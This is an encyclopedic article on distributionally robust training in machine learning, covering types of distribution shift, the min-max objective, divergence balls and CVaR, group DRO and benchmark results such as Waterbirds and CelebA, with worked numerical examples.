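# Distributionally robust training and how large a shift in the data a system must tolerate

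## Distribution shift and the idea of training for the worst case

Distributionally robust training fits a machine-learning model to perform acceptably under a whole set of data distributions, not only the one that produced its training examples. A distribution describes how often each kind of case occurs. The training examples come from the training distribution, and the cases the system handles in use come from the deployment distribution. Any difference between the two is called distribution shift. The method is the machine-learning branch of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which has roots in statistics, operations research and control theory.

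### Ordinary training and its assumption

Most models come out of a simpler procedure. An engineer collects $n$ examples $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$, each made up of an input (a medical scan, say) and the correct output (a diagnosis). The model has adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, and a loss function $\ell(\theta, \xi)$ measures how badly the model with those parameters does on the example $\xi$. Training is a search through the set $\Theta$ of allowed parameters for those with the lowest average loss:

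$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, \xi_i)$$

This ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It uses the average loss over the examples as an estimate of the loss in service. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons this estimate can be poor. The first is overfitting, in which a model trained on too few examples fits accidents of the sample. More examples from the same source reduce overfitting. The second is distribution shift, where more examples from the same source don't help because they only describe the wrong distribution more exactly.

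The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is a research agenda for engineers who put learned components into vehicles, hospitals and factories. It says that traditional machine learning has assumed one unchanging data distribution, and that its algorithms break down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

### What can change, and why

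The probability of an input $x$ occurring with an output $y$ is $P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, where $P(x)$ is how often the input occurs and $P(y \mid x)$ is how likely the output is given that input. A distribution shift can change either factor.

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. A road-sign recogniser trained on photographs taken in clear weather will encounter snow and darkness. A stop sign in the snow is still a stop sign, but the training data contained few images like it. A model that had learned the right answer for every possible input would be unaffected. Real models learn the answer only where they have examples, and sometimes for a bad reason. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Such a system can work well until it receives a photograph of a bear without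 snow.

In conditional shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes, often because of a factor that nobody recorded. For example, a clinic might train a model to predict influenza from patients' symptoms. If a new virus with the same symptoms spreads the next winter, patients will report much the same symptoms as before, but a smaller share of those patients will have influenza, and the model's inputs will not show why.

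In group shift, the proportions of different groups in a population change while the distribution of data within each group stays the same. This can happen when a hospital for military veterans installs an imaging model trained on a university hospital's patients. If the model's input reveals the group, this is covariate shift, because only the frequency of inputs changes. Otherwise, the relation between input and output can also change, which is conditional shift. Suppose a shadow on a scan is equally common in smokers and non-smokers, but 60% of the smokers who have it are ill, compared with 20% of the non-smokers. If 90% of patients are non-smokers, 24% of the patients with the shadow are ill; if half are non-smokers, the figure is 40%. For a model without access to smoking status, the relation between scan and illness has therefore changed, even though it is the same as before within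 each group.

The National Academies trace distribution shift to three causes:

- **Gaps in coverage.** The system enters conditions within its intended range that the training data covered poorly. In one of their illustrations, a robot's success rate at grasping objects drops drastically after changes to the scene or to the shape of the gripper.
- **Simulated training data.** Engineers often have to simulate rare and dangerous scenarios because real recordings are hard to come by, and the simulation differs from the world.
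- **Rare cases becoming common.** Statistical learning reaches a low overall error by giving up accuracy on rare cases to gain accuracy on common ones. If the rare cases multiply, so do the errors. The veterans' hospital belongs here.

The clinic with the new virus fits none of the three. Its data may have covered every list of symptoms thoroughly, with no simulator involved, but the relation between symptoms and disease still changed. The National Academies put novel diseases under a separate heading, "open worlds", in which a system keeps encountering things that were absent from its training data.

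### Two groups and two classifiers

An example with invented figures shows how much a classifier's overall error can change when the mix of cases changes. The classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) errs on 2% of cases from group A and 30% of cases from group B. If 90% of cases come from A and 10% from B, its overall error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. With an even mix, the error rises to 16%, even though the classifier and its accuracy within each group are the same.

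A second classifier errs on 5% of A and 12% of B, so its error is 5.7% on the original mix and 8.5% on the even one. An engineer who goes by average error on the original mix will keep the first classifier, whose error there is 4.8%, but one who thinks the mix may become even will want the second. The two classifiers have the same error rate when B supplies one case in seven.

### The min-max objective

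Distributionally robust training makes the second engineer's worry part of the objective:

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{B}_\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(\theta, \xi)\right], \qquad \mathcal{B}_\delta = \left\{ Q : D(Q, \hat{P}_n) \le \delta \right\}$$

The symbols $\theta$, $\Theta$, $\ell$ and $\xi$ mean what they meant above. $Q$ is a candidate for the deployment distribution, and $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, \xi)]$ is the expected loss if $Q$ turns out to be the true one. $\hat{P}_n$ is the empirical distribution, which gives each of the $n$ training examples the probability $1/n$. $D$ is a measure of how far $Q$ lies from $\hat{P}_n$; some versions compare probabilities, others count the cost of moving probability from one outcome to another. $\mathcal{B}_\delta$ is the ambiguity set, which holds every distribution within distance $\delta$, and $\delta$ is the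 radius. The abbreviation sup, for supremum, stands for the largest expected loss over the set, or for the value that the losses approach if none of them reaches it. (Blanchet and colleagues, like many others, write "uncertainty set" for the ambiguity set.)

The inner maximization finds, for each setting of the parameters, the distribution in the set that gives the largest expected loss. The outer minimization then chooses the parameters that make this largest loss as small as possible. It is as if an opponent inspected the finished model and then picked the distribution. The opponent picks second because a single model must face every distribution in the set without being retrained.

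In the two-group example, let the distance be the change in B's share of the cases. A radius of 40 percentage points lets that share rise from 10% to 50%. The even mix is the worst case for both classifiers, with error rates of 16% for the first and 8.5% for the second, so training selects the second. With a radius of 2 points, the worst-case share is 12% and the error rates are about 5.4% and 5.8%, so training selects the first. The choice changes at a radius of roughly 4.3 points. The radius therefore determines which model training produces, and it can't be derived from the classifiers' error rates.

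At radius zero, the set holds only the empirical distribution, and the objective is the same as in ordinary training. If the deployment distribution lies inside the set, the model's expected loss cannot exceed the worst-case value. A larger radius extends this guarantee to more distributions, but it never covers those outside the set. The drawback is conservatism, which means worse performance under expected conditions. The second classifier loses 0.9 percentage points on the original mix.

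### From Wald to machine learning

The worst-case rule is much older than its use in machine learning. Abraham Wald defined minimax decision rules in a 1939 paper, according to the University of St Andrews' *Abraham Wald*, and Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. The same idea, with gains in place of losses, is Wald's maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. *Towards Machine Wald* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) describes Wald's set-up, which drew on John von Neumann's game theory, as a game. The statistician chooses a procedure, the Universe chooses a distribution, and the statistician tries to minimize the risk under the worst distribution the Universe could choose.

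Herbert Scarf brought this way of thinking to a shopkeeper's problem in 1958. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, set it out in full. A newsvendor must order stock before knowing the demand, and unsold copies are worth nothing. The standard solution requires the whole distribution of demand. Scarf's newsvendor knows only the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, and wants the order with the best expected profit under the worst distribution that has that mean and that standard deviation. If a copy costs $c$ and sells for $p$, put $\eta = 1 - c/p$. Below a certain $\eta$ it is best to order nothing; above it, the best order is

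$$q^* = m + \frac{\sigma}{2} \cdot \frac{2\eta - 1}{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}}$$

Scarf used a mean demand of 50 and a variance of 50. When a copy costs a tenth of its price, the formula gives an order of 59, the same as for bell-shaped (normal) demand. When the cost is a hundredth of the price, the formula gives 85 and normal demand gives 66. The worst-case distribution behind the order of 85 is strange, with demand of 49 on 99% of days and 120 on the remaining 1%.

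Wang, Glynn and Ye, whom Das and colleagues quote, object that a decision built to withstand unrealistic distributions may do poorly under likelier ones. Das and colleagues reply that the newsvendor acts on the order quantity, not on the distribution, and that the same quantity is optimal for a demand distribution with a heavy tail, in which very large values are rare but not negligible. In their experiments with high-margin goods, the robust order beat the order tailored to a standard distribution once they mixed in even a little heavy-tailed demand. This is a fair defence of the method where demand has a heavy tail, but without one the robust order is too large.

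Scarf's problem is related to stochastic programming, which Beale and Dantzig introduced independently in 1955. Stochastic programming looks for the decision with the best expected result under a known distribution. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that it also supplies the theory behind ordinary training. From 1966, Jitka Dupačová and others studied a version called minimax stochastic programming, which replaces the known distribution with a set of distributions. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022) record in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the present name, distributionally robust optimization, caught on after Delage and Ye used it in 2010.

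Early ambiguity sets, like Scarf's, contained every distribution with specified values for a few averages, such as the mean and the variance. Very different distributions can share those values, so the sets always included implausible ones, however much data the user had. Kuhn and colleagues credit two groups, publishing in 2013 and 2016, with the alternative that most of the field has since adopted, which is to include all distributions within an adjustable radius of a reference distribution, usually the empirical one. This suited machine learning, where the empirical distribution is what engineers have available. Blanchet and colleagues list ridge regression, the LASSO and dropout, all standard ways of preventing overfitting, among the familiar methods that turned out to be distributionally robust in a precise sense.

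### Three things it is not

Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973, protects against the worst value of an uncertain quantity without using probabilities. For a classifier, that means looking only at the single worst case. Both classifiers above get at least one case wrong, so this criterion rates them equally. Rahimian and Mehrotra place DRO between stochastic and robust optimisation. DRO reduces to stochastic optimisation if the ambiguity set holds only the true distribution, and to robust optimisation if the set holds every distribution over the possible values, because the opponent can then put all the probability on the worst value. Leaving out probabilities can make a design too pessimistic to be practical because, as Owhadi and Scovel note, it ignores how unlikely it is that many independent quantities will go wrong together.

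Adaptation uses data from the deployment distribution. A hospital that knows its mix of patients can choose or retrain a model for that mix. Suppose one hospital has the original mix of A and B and another has the even mix. Picking the better classifier for each gives errors of 4.8% and 8.5%, while using the robust classifier for both gives 5.7% and 8.5%. Adaptation does at least as well at both hospitals, but someone must first collect local data, and the system is treating patients in the meantime. The National Academies warn that a single robust model may be extremely conservative, and they call for research that combines robustness with real-time adaptation, for instance by switching between several models.

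Robust statistics is easily confused with DRO because Peter Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981 for its methods of coping with outliers. Blanchet and colleagues distinguish the two by when the data are altered. In robust statistics, errors contaminate the data before the statistician makes a decision, and the task is to undo the damage. The statistician can therefore be optimistic and minimise the loss under the most favourable plausible correction to the data, which is a min-min problem. In DRO, the shift comes after the decision, when it is too late to correct, so the statistician minimises the loss under the worst plausible shift, which is a min-max problem.

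Distributionally robust training and robust statistics can treat the same data in opposite ways. If a tenth of the training examples have a high loss under the current model, distributionally robust training gives them more weight, while a method from robust statistics gives them less. The extra weight does harm if those examples have wrong labels, because the model should ignore them. But if they come from group B, discounting them does harm, because such cases may soon be common. The losses can be identical in both situations, so the engineer has to know something about how the data came to be.

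## Protection by reweighting the training examples

When the distance $D$ compares probabilities, the opponent in the min-max problem can do only one thing, which is to change how much each training example counts. Ordinary training gives each of the $n$ examples the weight $1/n$. A candidate distribution $Q$ gives example $i$ the weight $q_i$ instead, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The ratio $r_i = n q_i$ then says how many times as often the example occurs under $Q$ as in the training data. A divergence averages a penalty on these ratios:

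$$D_f(Q, \hat{P}_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(r_i), \qquad f \text{ convex}, \; f(1) = 0$$

Leaving the weights alone costs nothing, and the cost rises as they move away from $1/n$. The distributions with a divergence of at most $\delta$ form a divergence ball. With $f(t) = t \log t$ the measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in units called nats if the logarithm is natural. With $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ it is the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large ratios more heavily. (Many authors put a factor of one half in front, which halves the radius too.)

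A third option caps the ratios, so that no example may count more than $1/\alpha$ times as much as before. The opponent then does best by giving the full permitted weight to the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples and nothing to the rest. The resulting expected loss is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. CVaR is a standard measure in finance. Kuhn and colleagues note that many other risk measures used there have a similar form, because every "coherent" risk measure, under a technical condition, equals a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

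### The two groups again

In the two-group example, moving from the 90/10 mix to an even one multiplies the weight of each A case by 5/9 and that of each B case by 5. The size of this shift is

$$\text{KL} = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}, \qquad \chi^2 = 0.9\left(\tfrac{5}{9} - 1\right)^2 + 0.1\,(5-1)^2 \approx 1.78$$

The largest ratio is 5, so the matching CVaR is the one for the worst 20% of cases.

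A ball of any of these sizes contains the even mix and many other distributions. If the opponent may change only the shares of the two groups, with no ratio above 5, the first classifier's worst error is the 16% of the even mix. An opponent who may reweight single examples gains nothing by adding weight to the B cases that the classifier gets right. The errors make up 4.8% of all cases, so counting each of them five times gives an error of 24%. In the resulting distribution, the classifier's mistakes are five times as common in both groups, which no change in the mix of A and B could produce.

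### From the inner maximum to a weighted loss

Taken literally, the min-max problem requires a search over $n$ weights at every step of training. Duality, a standard tool of optimisation, replaces this search with a minimisation over one or two numbers. For CVaR the argument takes a single line. Write $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$ and pick any threshold $\eta$. Since the weights sum to one and none exceeds $1/(\alpha n)$,

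$$\sum_i q_i \ell_i = \eta + \sum_i q_i(\ell_i - \eta) \;\le\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i \max(\ell_i - \eta,\, 0)$$

The two sides are equal if $\eta$ lies at the edge of the worst fraction $\alpha$ and the opponent puts the full weight on everything beyond it. CVaR is therefore the minimum of the right-hand side over $\eta$.

Suppose that, of ten examples, three have losses of 2, 1 and 0.5, and the other seven each have a loss of 0.1. The worst 20% are the first two, with an average loss of 1.5. The formula with $\eta = 0.5$ also gives $0.5 + (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.5$, while $\eta = 0$ gives 2.1.

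The engineer can now minimise over $\theta$ and $\eta$ together, and the objective is again an average over examples. It therefore suits stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train large models, which draws a few examples at a time and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on those examples. If the loss on a drawn example exceeds $\eta$, the parameters take a step $1/\alpha$ times the normal size. Otherwise they do not change. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the threshold $\eta$ rises by four units after a loss above it and falls by one after a loss below it, so it settles where one example in five has a loss above it.

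For other divergences, Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state a general dual with a second number, $\lambda$, which acts as the price the opponent pays per unit of divergence. For KL it reads

$$\min_{\lambda > 0,\, \eta} \; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i e^{(\ell_i - \eta)/\lambda} - \lambda + \eta + \lambda\delta$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\eta$ to zero gives $\eta = \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\right)$. With that value the first two terms cancel, leaving

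$$\min_{\lambda > 0} \; \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\right) + \lambda\delta$$

The gradient of this expression with respect to $\theta$ is a weighted sum of the gradients of the single losses, with weights

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}$$

Here there is no cut-off, so every example keeps some influence. Among the ten examples above, the one with a loss of 2 gets 38% of the weight at $\lambda = 1$ and 75% at $\lambda = 0.5$, against 10% in ordinary training. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights approach equality. A numerical search can find the $\lambda$ that corresponds to a given radius. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, instead treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune.

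A simpler algorithm avoids the threshold altogether:

1. Draw a small batch of examples and compute their losses.
2. Find the opponent's best weights for this batch alone.
3. Take a step along the weighted sum of the gradients.

For CVaR with $\alpha = 0.2$, this means averaging the gradients of the worst fifth of the batch. The resulting estimate is biased, because an opponent confined to ten examples raises the loss less on average than one who can choose from the whole dataset. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that for CVaR this bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\alpha m}$, where $m$ is the batch size. In their experiments with digits and with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the bias became negligible at batches as small as ten, and their methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations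 than methods that use all the data at each step. The proofs assume convex losses, which neural networks do not have. A chi-squared ball of fixed radius is harder to handle because its extra multiplier makes the dual unstable. Levy and colleagues avoid this by penalizing divergence and adjusting the strength of the penalty.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

Duchi and Namkoong point out that CVaR at level $\alpha$ equals the expected loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the whole, such as the worst 20% of cases when $\alpha = 0.2$. A model with a low CVaR therefore has a low average loss on every subpopulation of at least that size, including those the engineer hasn't thought of. They call this uniform performance.

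One test replaced up to 10% of a set of handwritten digits with typewritten ones, without marking which were which for the classifier. At 10%, training with a chi-squared ball cut the error on typewritten digits from 2.1% to 0.6%, and on the typewritten 9, a hard case, from 3.4% to 0.6%. Error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Protecting against larger shifts also requires more data. If the penalty $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$, the excess worst-case loss falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $k \ge 2$, but only as $n^{-1/3}$ for $k = 1.5$, which admits larger shifts. Halving the excess then takes eight times as many examples, instead of four times as many when $k \ge 2$. Duchi and Namkoong prove that in the worst case no method improves on these rates by more than a logarithmic factor, because the result can depend on rare, high losses and the sample has to be large enough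 to contain some.

For a chi-squared ball, the robust loss has a second reading, as a penalty on variance. If $\bar{\ell}$ is the average loss and $s$ its standard deviation over the examples, then by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality

$$\max_{Q:\, \chi^2 \le \delta} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \bar{\ell} + \sqrt{\delta}\, s$$

as long as the opponent's ideal ratios, $r_i = 1 + \sqrt{\delta}\,(\ell_i - \bar{\ell})/s$, are all non-negative. (If some are negative, the right-hand side is still an upper bound.) The formula also works for groups. The first classifier has an average error of 4.8%, with a standard deviation between groups of 8.4 points. At $\delta = 1.78$ the worst case is $4.8 + 1.33 \times 8.4 = 16\%$, as before. For the second classifier, the standard deviation is only 2.1 points and the worst case 8.5%.

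*Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) is the source of this link. Penalising the standard deviation directly usually gives a non-convex problem, in which an optimiser can get stuck far from the best solution, whereas the robust loss is convex whenever the original loss is. Duchi and Namkoong shrink the radius in proportion to $1/n$ because they want to protect against sampling error. Protection against distribution shift needs a radius that stays fixed as $n$ grows.

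*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to minorities whose members the developer cannot identify, such as speakers with an accent that a speech recogniser handles badly. If these users stop using the product, the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the next model works even less well for them. In a simulation with two groups of equal size, where users left at a rate equal to their error rate, ordinary training was fair at first, but in most runs one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds. Robust training kept that group's accuracy at around 80%.

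Their algorithm minimises the average of $\max(\ell_i - \eta, 0)^2$, so it ignores examples whose loss is below the threshold $\eta$ and squares the excess loss of the others. They prove that a chi-squared radius of $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ is enough to cover a minority of share $\alpha$. For a minority of 10% this radius is 81, which is much larger than necessary, because the divergence of such a group from the whole population cannot exceed $1/\alpha - 1 = 9$.

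Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on autocomplete systems trained on tweets in two American English dialects. They had a thousand online workers retype tweets with these systems, rate the systems and say whether they would keep using them. They then used the answers to simulate changes in user numbers. For the minority dialect, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight decline for the majority dialect. However, Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for decisions on loans, admissions or criminality, because the worst-off cases it picks out may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

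### Data that nobody collected

Every distribution in a divergence ball is a reweighting of the training examples, so an input missing from the data has probability zero under all of them. Reweighting clear-weather photographs, for example, cannot produce a stop sign in the snow. In the digit experiment, robust training barely helped when the training set had no typewritten digits. The error on typewritten digits fell from 17.4% to 16.8%, but the error on the typewritten 6 rose from 35.6% to 38.4%. When the training set had six typewritten images per digit among about six thousand, robust training cut the error on the typewritten 6 from 21.1% to 14.3%.

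The opponent can use only cases that occur in the training data, but it can still cause conditional shift because it reweights pairs of inputs and outputs. If a clinic's records include patients with the same symptoms both with and without influenza, the opponent can make those without influenza more common, which is roughly what a new virus would do.

One way around the restriction is to choose a distance that lets the opponent move examples as well as reweight them. Another is to enrich the data before reweighting. Hanselle and colleagues do this in a single procedure, which may first add noise to the inputs or blend pairs of examples (a technique known as Mixup) and then applies the KL weights. In their tests on images and on models of human preferences, well-chosen combinations often beat the best single method, though the best combination differed from task to task. The blended examples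 extend the ambiguity set only in directions that the engineer thought of. For example, the engineer has to anticipate snow and add it to the photographs, because the procedure doesn't identify missing conditions.

### Outliers attract the weight

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) measured how much wrong labels and other outliers harm robust training. The first tests used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Both CVaR and chi-squared training did worse than ordinary training, even on the worst-off demographic group, and their accuracy varied sharply from one pass over the data to the next.

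The team then removed about a fifth of the 5,049 training examples over five rounds, each time dropping the 200 with the highest loss under an ordinary model. Robust training was accurate and stable on the remaining examples. This result alone is weak evidence, because the procedure discards hard but correct examples along with faulty ones. Stronger evidence came from flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned set, which hardly affected ordinary training but badly damaged both robust versions.

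Zhai and colleagues' remedy, DORO, drops the small fraction $\varepsilon$ of each batch with the highest losses and lets the opponent reweight the rest. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, accuracy on the worst of 16 groups was 54% with ordinary training, 66% with CVaR and 72% with CVaR plus DORO. However, they used group labels to pick the best version of each model, and they found that choosing well without such labels is very hard.

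Dropping examples by their loss alone also cannot distinguish faulty records from those of a small minority, a problem that Hashimoto and colleagues had left open. On CelebA, the best results came from dropping 0.5% of the examples, while the smallest group made up about 0.8%. Dropping a somewhat larger fraction $\varepsilon$ could have removed the group the method was meant to protect.

A negative $\lambda$ in the KL formula gives high losses less weight, as robust statistics does. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) cites earlier work in which models trained this way withstood corrupted data. But this weighting gives up the protection against shift. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025), a method that seeks both kinds of protection should reduce to standard distributionally robust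 training when the data are clean, and to standard outlier-resistant learning when there is no shift. The same paper reports that many earlier methods that combine the two have difficulty preserving such properties or lack guarantees of efficient computation.

### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

In classification, robust training can fail by choosing the same classifier as ordinary training. The second classifier has an average error of 5.7%, so its error over the worst 20% of single cases is 5.7% / 0.2 = 28.5%, compared with 24% for the first. The first classifier therefore ranks ahead under the worst-case reweighting of examples, as it does in ordinary training, whereas the second ranks ahead under the worst-case reweighting of groups.

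*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves that this result does not depend on the particular figures. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, all errors count equally, and the opponent shifts as much weight onto them as the ball allows. The worst-case error then depends only on the average error and rises with it, so the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest worst-case error. (If the ball is so large that the worst-case error reaches 100%, that error no longer distinguishes between classifiers.) The 24% comes from a formula in *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021), which gives the worst-case error for CVaR as the average error divided by $\alpha$, capped at 1.

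Engineers usually train with a smooth substitute for the error count, such as the logistic loss, which also depends on how wrong a prediction is. Hu and colleagues showed that if the model can represent any function and the training distribution is fully known, robust training with such a loss has a solution that makes the same decisions as the best classifier for the training distribution. They also showed that if the model is limited and the data finite, a robust solution is also a solution (strictly, a stationary point) of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. Such a classifier can differ from the ordinary one, so the gains on typewritten digits do not contradict the theorem. But a steeper loss is not guaranteed to lower the error rate after a shift, and it makes the model more sensitive to outliers. Regression does not have this problem, because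 the engineer cares about the same loss in training and in use.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* describes an exception to the formula, which applies to deterministic classifiers. A classifier that chooses at random among several models can do better on the worst cases with the same average error. If it had the same 4.8% chance of erring on every case, its expected error on the worst 20% of cases would also be 4.8%. Choosing at random helps only if the models err on different cases.

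As a remedy, Hu and colleagues restrict the opponent. The user sorts the training data into groups, for instance by class or place of collection, and the opponent must give every example in a group the same ratio. Hu and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets, using linear models and a KL radius of 0.5, almost exactly the size of the shift from a 90/10 mix to an even one. On Adult, a set of census records, the average error was 15.3% with ordinary training and 15.4% with example-level robust training, and under the worst mix of classes it was 30.4% with both. Requiring equal ratios within each class lowered the worst-mix error to 19.1% but raised the average error to 18.7%. The worst-mix error also fell on six of the other seven datasets and was practically unchanged on the last.

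## Protection when the relevant groups are known

Hu and colleagues used a KL radius to limit how far the mix of groups could change. Group DRO keeps the groups and drops the radius. An engineer labels each training example with its group, and the ambiguity set then contains every possible mixture of the groups:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \left\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \right\}$$

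Here $m$ is the number of groups and $P_g$ is the distribution of the data within group $g$. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the expected loss on group $g$, the expected loss under a mixture is the weighted average $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when the group with the highest loss gets all the weight. Therefore

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, \xi)] = \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

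Protecting against infinitely many mixtures of the groups therefore means lowering the loss of the worst group. Training requires group labels, but the trained model takes only the input.

In the two-group example, the shares of A and B in the training data no longer affect how the classifiers are ranked. Group DRO ranks the second classifier above the first, because its worst-group error is 12% rather than 30%, even if B supplies one case in a million. It would rank a third classifier that errs on 11% of each group higher still, because it prepares for a population made up entirely of B. On the original mix, however, the third classifier's error is also 11%, almost twice the second's 5.7%.

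### The online algorithm

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied group DRO to large neural networks. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta$ is a small step size.
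3. Rescale the weights of all groups so that they sum to one.
4. Move the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on the example, by a step proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, the step size is 0.1, and the losses stay at 0.2 and 2. After ten draws from each group, the weights are 14% and 86%. In real training, the loss of the more heavily weighted group falls, and once the two losses are equal, the gap between the weights stops growing.

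Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which switched at each step to the group with the highest average loss, was unstable in some settings. Their version shifts its focus toward high-loss groups gradually. They prove that, when the losses are convex, the expected gap between its worst-group loss and the lowest achievable worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The time for a pass over the data differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

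### The founding experiment

The experiment used three datasets, each with a known shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no necessary connection to that answer. Each group consists of the examples that have the same correct answer and the same value of the shortcut.

- **Waterbirds** consists of bird photographs pasted onto landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the birds in each class appear against the matching background. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) lists the group sizes: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land.
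- **CelebA**, the face photographs from the DORO tests, here serves to recognise blond hair. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.
- **MultiNLI** contains pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions, and only 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs combine such a word with a second sentence that follows from the first.

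Sagawa and colleagues took networks already trained on large general collections of images or text and trained them further on each dataset. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent. Early stopping means ending training after one pass over the images, or three over the sentences.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
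| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and almost nothing on MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, including the rare ones. If the loss is zero on every example, it is zero on average and zero in the worst group, so the model is already optimal for both objectives. Reweighting the groups changes nothing, because any weight times zero is zero. A network can reach this point by memorising the 56 waterbirds on land while relying on the background everywhere else, and it will then fail on new waterbirds on land. (The gain of 17 points on Waterbirds doesn't fit this account well, since both versions fitted the training data perfectly there too.)

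The robust objective matters once the network can no longer fit every training example, because the objective then affects which examples the network gets wrong. Early stopping can prevent a full fit, as can a strong penalty on large parameters, which Sagawa and colleagues set at 10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds. Under that penalty, ordinary training fitted only 35.7% of the worst group's training images and scored 21.3% on that group in the test. Group DRO fitted 97.5% and scored 84.6%. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.8 points below that of ordinary training.

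Overfitting was still worse in small groups. In the penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

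### Simpler methods with similar results

An engineer could also protect rare groups by balancing the data once and then training in the ordinary way. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, some fixed set of weights gives the same model as the robust objective. For non-convex losses, they construct an example with two data points in which the robust solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a worst loss of 1.0. Even when suitable weights exist, the engineer has to solve the robust problem first to find them.

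A crude choice of weights does well in practice. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, discarded examples at random until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. Across four datasets (the three above and a collection of online comments), this balancing averaged 78.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 80.5% for group DRO, and each pass over the data took about a seventh of the time. The whole difference in accuracy comes from MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 78.0% and balancing 68.9%. On the other three datasets, balancing averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%.

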